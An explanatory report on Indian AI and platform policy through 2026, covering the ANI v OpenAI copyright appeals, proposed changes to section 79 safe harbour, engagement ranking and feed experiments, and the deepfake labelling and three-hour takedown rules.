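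Before the order, the risk of losing in court gave developers some reason to buy a licence or accept a royalty. Bhalla and Singhal think publishers will now find it considerably harder to make developers pay for training.

But all of these findings are prima facie, so it is an overstatement to say that Indian courts have declared AI training legal. According to Fox Mandal's *Delhi High Court holds AI training to be prima facie fair dealing*, Bansal recorded that the findings would have no bearing on the final outcome, and left for trial the question of whether OpenAI permanently stores articles in a way that lets its models reproduce them. Months before the order, the DPIIT committee had pointed out that even detailed judgments on interim injunctions set no precedent in India.

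### Both sides appeal

ANI appealed, and on 15 September 2026 two judges of the same court, Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora, told OpenAI to respond. ANI argues that Indian law has specific exceptions for fair dealing, not the broader American doctrine of fair use, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). ANI also says that "private or personal use, including research" can't cover large-scale commercial exploitation.

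American law introduces its list of fair use purposes with "such as", so a court can accept others, whereas Indian fair dealing requires a defendant to fit a listed purpose. Bansal knew this, and his judgment corrects "fair use" in the court's own list of issues to "fair dealing". ANI therefore has to show that he stretched the listed purpose too far. It also has to deal with earlier Delhi High Court decisions that treated the two terms as interchangeable.

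Developers can't be sure of winning under American law either. In 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled that Meta's and Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but they disagreed about harm to authors. The judge in Meta's case found it hard to imagine that such training could be fair if it led to endless competing works. Meta won because the authors hadn't offered evidence of that harm.

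OpenAI is also challenging part of the order. In a filing on 21 November 2026, it asked the court to rule that Indian copyright law doesn't reach training on servers abroad, and argued that merely accessing content isn't infringement. ANI replied that the training starts with taking content from its website in India. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026) carries the Reuters report on the filing. (Reuters owns 26% of ANI, and says it isn't involved in the agency's operations.)

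If OpenAI wins on this point, Indian publishers may be unable to sue in India over training done abroad, even if the court reads fair dealing narrowly. Companies that train in India would still have to comply with Indian copyright law. That would be an odd result for a country trying to build its own models, and it might encourage companies to train elsewhere. The court was due to hear the appeal on 5 December 2026.

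### A minister in favour and a committee gone quiet

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, Vaishnaw called for AI platforms to share revenue with publishers, but he didn't distinguish between using news to train models and using it to answer questions. The DPIIT proposal covers only training, so a publisher could receive its royalty every year and still lose readers to chatbots that summarise the day's articles.

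The next step is up to the commerce ministry. In December 2025 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister there, told the Lok Sabha that the government was reviewing whether the Copyright Act could cope with generative AI, according to Thyagarajan's *Copyright Act being reviewed to address challenges posed by generative AI*. The committee was to write a second working paper on who, if anyone, owns what AI produces, and who is liable when it infringes copyright. Pande said the paper would follow in about two months, and LexisNexis expected the government to propose an amendment to the Act after that.

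The committee had not prepared the paper by 4 October 2026, about eight months after it was due, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

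## Misinformation, algorithmic bias and the responsibility of platforms

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it knows that. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive. If a man invents a story about a kidnapping gang to start a panic, he is spreading disinformation, while his aunt, who believes it and forwards it to relatives, is spreading misinformation. Vaishnaw spoke of "fake news and disinformation", but his complaint that platforms don't verify posts also applies to false posts shared by people who believe them.

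"Fake news" is harder to define. *Review of Mechanism to Curb Fake News* (Sriram, 2025) reports that a parliamentary committee found that no Indian law defines it and recommended a definition. If platforms had to remove fake news without a legal definition, they or officials would have to decide what counts.

Vaishnaw also uses "algorithmic bias" in an unusual sense. A loan-scoring program is biased in the usual sense if it rejects women whose income and repayment record match those of men it accepts. A feed that showed the same inflammatory video to every Indian would treat everyone alike, so it would be biased only in Vaishnaw's sense. To address the bias, a lender can compare its error rates for men and women, while a social network would have to change the criteria it uses to rank posts.

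The ambiguity of "algorithmic bias" matters more when a minister attaches a penalty to the term. On 16 November 2023, exactly a year before the speech, Rajeev Chandrasekhar said that people harmed by "algorithmic bias" could file police complaints against platforms, and that safe harbour would not apply (The Morung Express, *Platforms with AI bias won't get sanctuary under safe harbour provision*).

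### The case for more liability

Vaishnaw argued that platforms should bear more responsibility because they don't check posts, because safe harbour was designed for the small internet of the 1990s, and because India is so diverse. According to News Arena, he also said it was well known that riots, terrorism and interference in democratic processes had occurred because platforms "shied away from their responsibility", but he named no specific case. Riots usually have several causes, and even if a rumour on a platform contributed to one, heavier liability might not have prevented it.

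As the internet has grown, more people can see a false post, but platforms also have far more posts to check. Raj points out in *India May Scrap Safe Harbour for Social Media Platforms* that YouTube receives millions of videos a day and that Google couldn't reasonably check each one before it appears. The history is also less simple than Vaishnaw suggested, because although safe harbour is an idea from the 1990s, Parliament rewrote India's version in 2008, when YouTube and Facebook already existed.

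His point about diversity is a good argument for employing moderators who understand Assamese or Tamil. The government demanded roughly this in August 2026, when it told Meta to take more account of India's languages and cultures in its moderation, according to The New Indian Express' *‘Safe harbour won’t cover CSAM violations’* (2026). Diversity may also justify heavier liability, but that depends on whether platforms would respond by moderating better or just by deleting more.

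### How a platform keeps or loses its protection

Section 79 protects the video site from liability for the video that falsely accuses a shopkeeper of theft, but only if the site meets certain conditions. The first, reproduced in LawGist's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases*, is that the site must either do no more than provide access to a communication system, or not start the transmission, select the receiver, or "select or modify the information". The site must also exercise due diligence and follow the rules that the government makes under the Act.

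A platform loses the protection if it helps or induces someone to break the law with the content. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) explains that a platform also loses it by failing to remove unlawful material after learning of it through a court order or government notice. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a private complaint generally isn't enough, so an email from the shopkeeper doesn't end the site's protection.

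Without safe harbour, a platform would still be liable only if the shopkeeper proved that the video defamed him and that the site was legally responsible for it. Much misinformation is also lawful. A post claiming that onions cure colds misleads people but probably breaks no law, so removing safe harbour wouldn't make a platform liable for it. Vaishnaw's remedy is much better suited to defamation and incitement than to ordinary falsehood.

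### How ranking orders two posts

Vaishnaw also argued that ranking systems promote provocative posts because engagement brings in revenue. A ranking system typically predicts how likely a user is to like, comment on or share each post, gives each action a weight, and adds up the results.

Suppose the Pune newspaper posts its report on the cancelled flyover. Someone else posts a false claim that the city cancelled the flyover to spite one religious community. The figures below are invented. A like is worth 1 point, a comment 10 and a share 20, because comments and shares bring more people back to the platform.

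| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper's report | 6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.21 |
| False claim | 4% | 3% | 2% | 0.74 |

The report scores 0.06 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.21, and the false claim scores 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.74, so the user sees the false claim first, although she is more likely to "like" the report. Some people will comment that the claim is false, but their comments raise its score as much as angry agreement does.

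This can happen even if nobody at the platform prefers the false claim, because the formula has no term for truth. An equally infuriating true story would score just as high. The platform could add a term for truth, for example by multiplying a post's score by 0.2 if fact-checkers have rejected it. The false claim would then score about 0.15 and fall below the report. But fact-checkers need time, and most of the sharing may be over before they finish.

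### What experiments found

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested part of this argument on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the top posts in each user's engagement-based feed with the latest posts from accounts the user followed. Among political posts, 62% in the engagement-based feed expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users didn't prefer the political posts in the engagement-based feed, which suggests engagement is a poor measure of what people want.

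The researchers also tried ordering posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have shown people more posts they already agreed with.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) studied the effect on readers in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. The extension used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up for some users and down for others. Users' feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when they saw less of this material and colder when they saw more. The shift is small, but the researchers compare it to about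 three years of change in American attitudes.

Neither experiment tested whether ranking promotes falsehood, and an earlier one gives some reason to doubt that it does. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users saw more material from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes barely changed. Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place for part of that time, so its ranking may have performed better than usual.

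Vaishnaw was probably right that engagement ranking favours angry posts. The evidence that it favours false posts over true ones is weaker, and all three experiments took place in the United States. A law that simply banned ranking could make misinformation worse.

### Labels for AI-generated content

On 12 December 2025, Vaishnaw told the Rajya Sabha that a broad framework against fake news already existed. News On AIR's *Govt Strengthens Framework Against Fake News* (2025) lists its main parts: a code of ethics for digital news publishers, a programme code for television, and a government unit that checks news about the central government. None of them governs how a platform ranks posts. Sriram reports that three months earlier the parliamentary committee had recommended transparency in algorithms, stricter fines for repeat offenders and an independent regulator for platforms.

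The government next addressed deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. It issued new rules on 10 February 2026 that took effect ten days later. According to LiveLaw, they apply to audio and visual material artificially created or altered to look like a real person or event. Routine editing is exempt. Platforms must make sure that such material carries a label and information about its origin. According to the legal publisher Chambers, large platforms must also ask users to declare it and then check those declarations.

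An earlier draft required the label to cover at least 10% of an image or the first 10% of an audio clip, but the final rules dropped that requirement. Telangana Today's *Social media platforms must share revenue fairly with content creators* (2026) still described the draft on 26 February, after the final rules had taken effect.

The rules also give platforms three hours to remove unlawful content after an official or court flags it, down from 36. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) says the deadline applies to AI-generated content, but the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, says it covers flagged unlawful content generally.

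Labeling a video as artificial helps viewers when somebody has faked a news anchor recommending an investment. It doesn't help with the false flyover post, which is plain text, or with a genuine photograph of a riot that someone passes off as a picture of a different city.

### Hotel owners and Meta's algorithms

At the DNPA conference on 26 February 2026, Vaishnaw compared platforms to hotel owners, who must ensure that nobody uses their premises for illegal activities. He said platforms must likewise ensure that the content they host complies with the law, according to Onmanorama. This position was much firmer than the questions he raised in 2024.

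The comparison supports less than he wanted. A hotel owner doesn't monitor every room, and people mostly blame him when he knew about a crime and did nothing. Section 79 already works in much the same way. The comparison is more useful for ranking, because an owner who puts up a lobby sign directing guests to an illegal casino in the hotel can hardly claim that he only rented out the room.

The government raised content ranking with Meta in the summer, after an incident that had little to do with misinformation. On 23 July Facebook briefly blocked a video in which Narendra Modi addressed students protesting about leaked exam papers. Meta blamed an error by its AI filters. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, met Vaishnaw on two consecutive days in August and apologised. Officials also asked how Meta decides which content people see, according to Business Standard's *Govt tells Meta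 to ensure strict adherence to Indian law, content rules* (2026).

*Meta acknowledges gaps in algorithms during talks with Indian Govt* (Singh, 2026) reports that Meta admitted to gaps in its algorithms and failures in dealing with deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. The article relies on unnamed sources and doesn't explain what the gaps were. Later that month the government was still asking for more progress on transparency.

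### Is ranking a form of publishing?

The talks turned into an argument about Meta's legal status. According to Singh (2026), in *Govt vs Meta*, officials reasoned that a company that chooses what people see is acting as a publisher and is therefore responsible for what it publishes. By November the IT ministry was considering withdrawing safe harbour from social media platforms that use algorithms to rank, promote or suppress posts. Internet providers, telecom operators and peer-to-peer messaging services would keep it, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*, which summarises reporting by The Indian Express.

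The wording of section 79 gives the officials some support, because a ranking system arguably selects both the information and the receiver. But they also told Business Standard that the change would require amending the Act. If ranking already disqualified a platform, the government could argue that in court without an amendment.

If a law also withdrew safe harbour for suppressing posts, platforms could lose protection for removing deepfakes and child abuse material, which would be perverse because the government wants them to find and remove it. A narrower law could keep safe harbour for hosting a video and withdraw it only for recommending the video to people who hadn't looked for it.

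In an order of 15 October 2026, the Supreme Court called for proportionate penalties such as fines, with loss of safe harbour as a last resort. It said that loss of safe harbour was too drastic for routine breaches and too weak a deterrent against persistent ones.

### Lawful speech and political pressure

Heavier liability gives platforms a reason to remove lawful posts. Suppose a video accusing a shopkeeper of wrongdoing earns a site 50 rupees in advertising, and the site's lawyers think there is a 1% chance that it will lead to a judgment of 100,000 rupees. The expected cost is 1,000 rupees, so the site does better by deleting the video, even though it is 99% likely to be safe. This calculation ignores the public's interest in hearing the accusation if it is true.

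A three-hour deadline makes this worse, because a platform has little time to question an order. SabrangIndia's *Synthetic Content, Three-Hour Compliance and the Risk of Over-Removal* raises concerns about due process and officials' wider power to order removals. NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026) reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, said the February rules violated users' rights and contained "sweeping new prohibitions" that weren't in the public draft.

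Critics also fear that a government able to threaten a platform's safe harbour will use the threat against its opponents. In September 2024, two months before the speech, the Bombay High Court struck down a rule under which platforms risked losing this protection if they left up posts about the government that an official fact-checking unit had marked as false.

The events of 2026 strengthened the case. Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of 'safe harbour' protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee, chaired by a member of the ruling party, warned that Meta could lose safe harbour unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for the removal of Modi's video. According to Free Press Journal, safe harbour was being reconsidered partly because "a section of the establishment" was concerned that algorithms had amplified opposition voices over official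 messages. If so, some supporters of the change object to lawful political speech. The blocked video also illustrates the other danger, since automatic filters wrongly removed a post by the prime minister, and most people can't summon Meta's executives to get a post restored.

In reply, ministry officials told Singh (2026), in *India tells Meta*, that the government wants platforms to obey Indian law and reduce harm, and does not want to censor legitimate reporting. They noted that Australia, Britain and France had also pressed technology companies on safety. That is a fair defence of regulation in general, but it doesn't explain why an apology to the prime minister should affect a company's legal protection.

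In an advisory reported on 2 December 2026, the ministry called on platforms to share takedown notices with the users whose posts they affect, including the action taken and the alleged violation. This is a modest safeguard, since users can challenge a takedown more easily when they know the reason for it. But the advisory doesn't cover blocking orders under section 69A, a separate power in the Act, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026).

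### The planned AI law

On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He wanted it to focus on safety, and called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society". He also said laws alone couldn't regulate AI and the industry had to take "the primary responsibility", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

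Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that only months earlier the government had seen no need for a law covering AI across all sectors.

The consultation paper was still delayed on 6 December. The IT ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). In October Vaishnaw had said the paper would also cover cybersecurity, psychological disorders and skills, but reports of his announcement don't mention engagement ranking. Any change on engagement ranking is more likely to come through the proposal to amend section 79, which officials expect to take some time.
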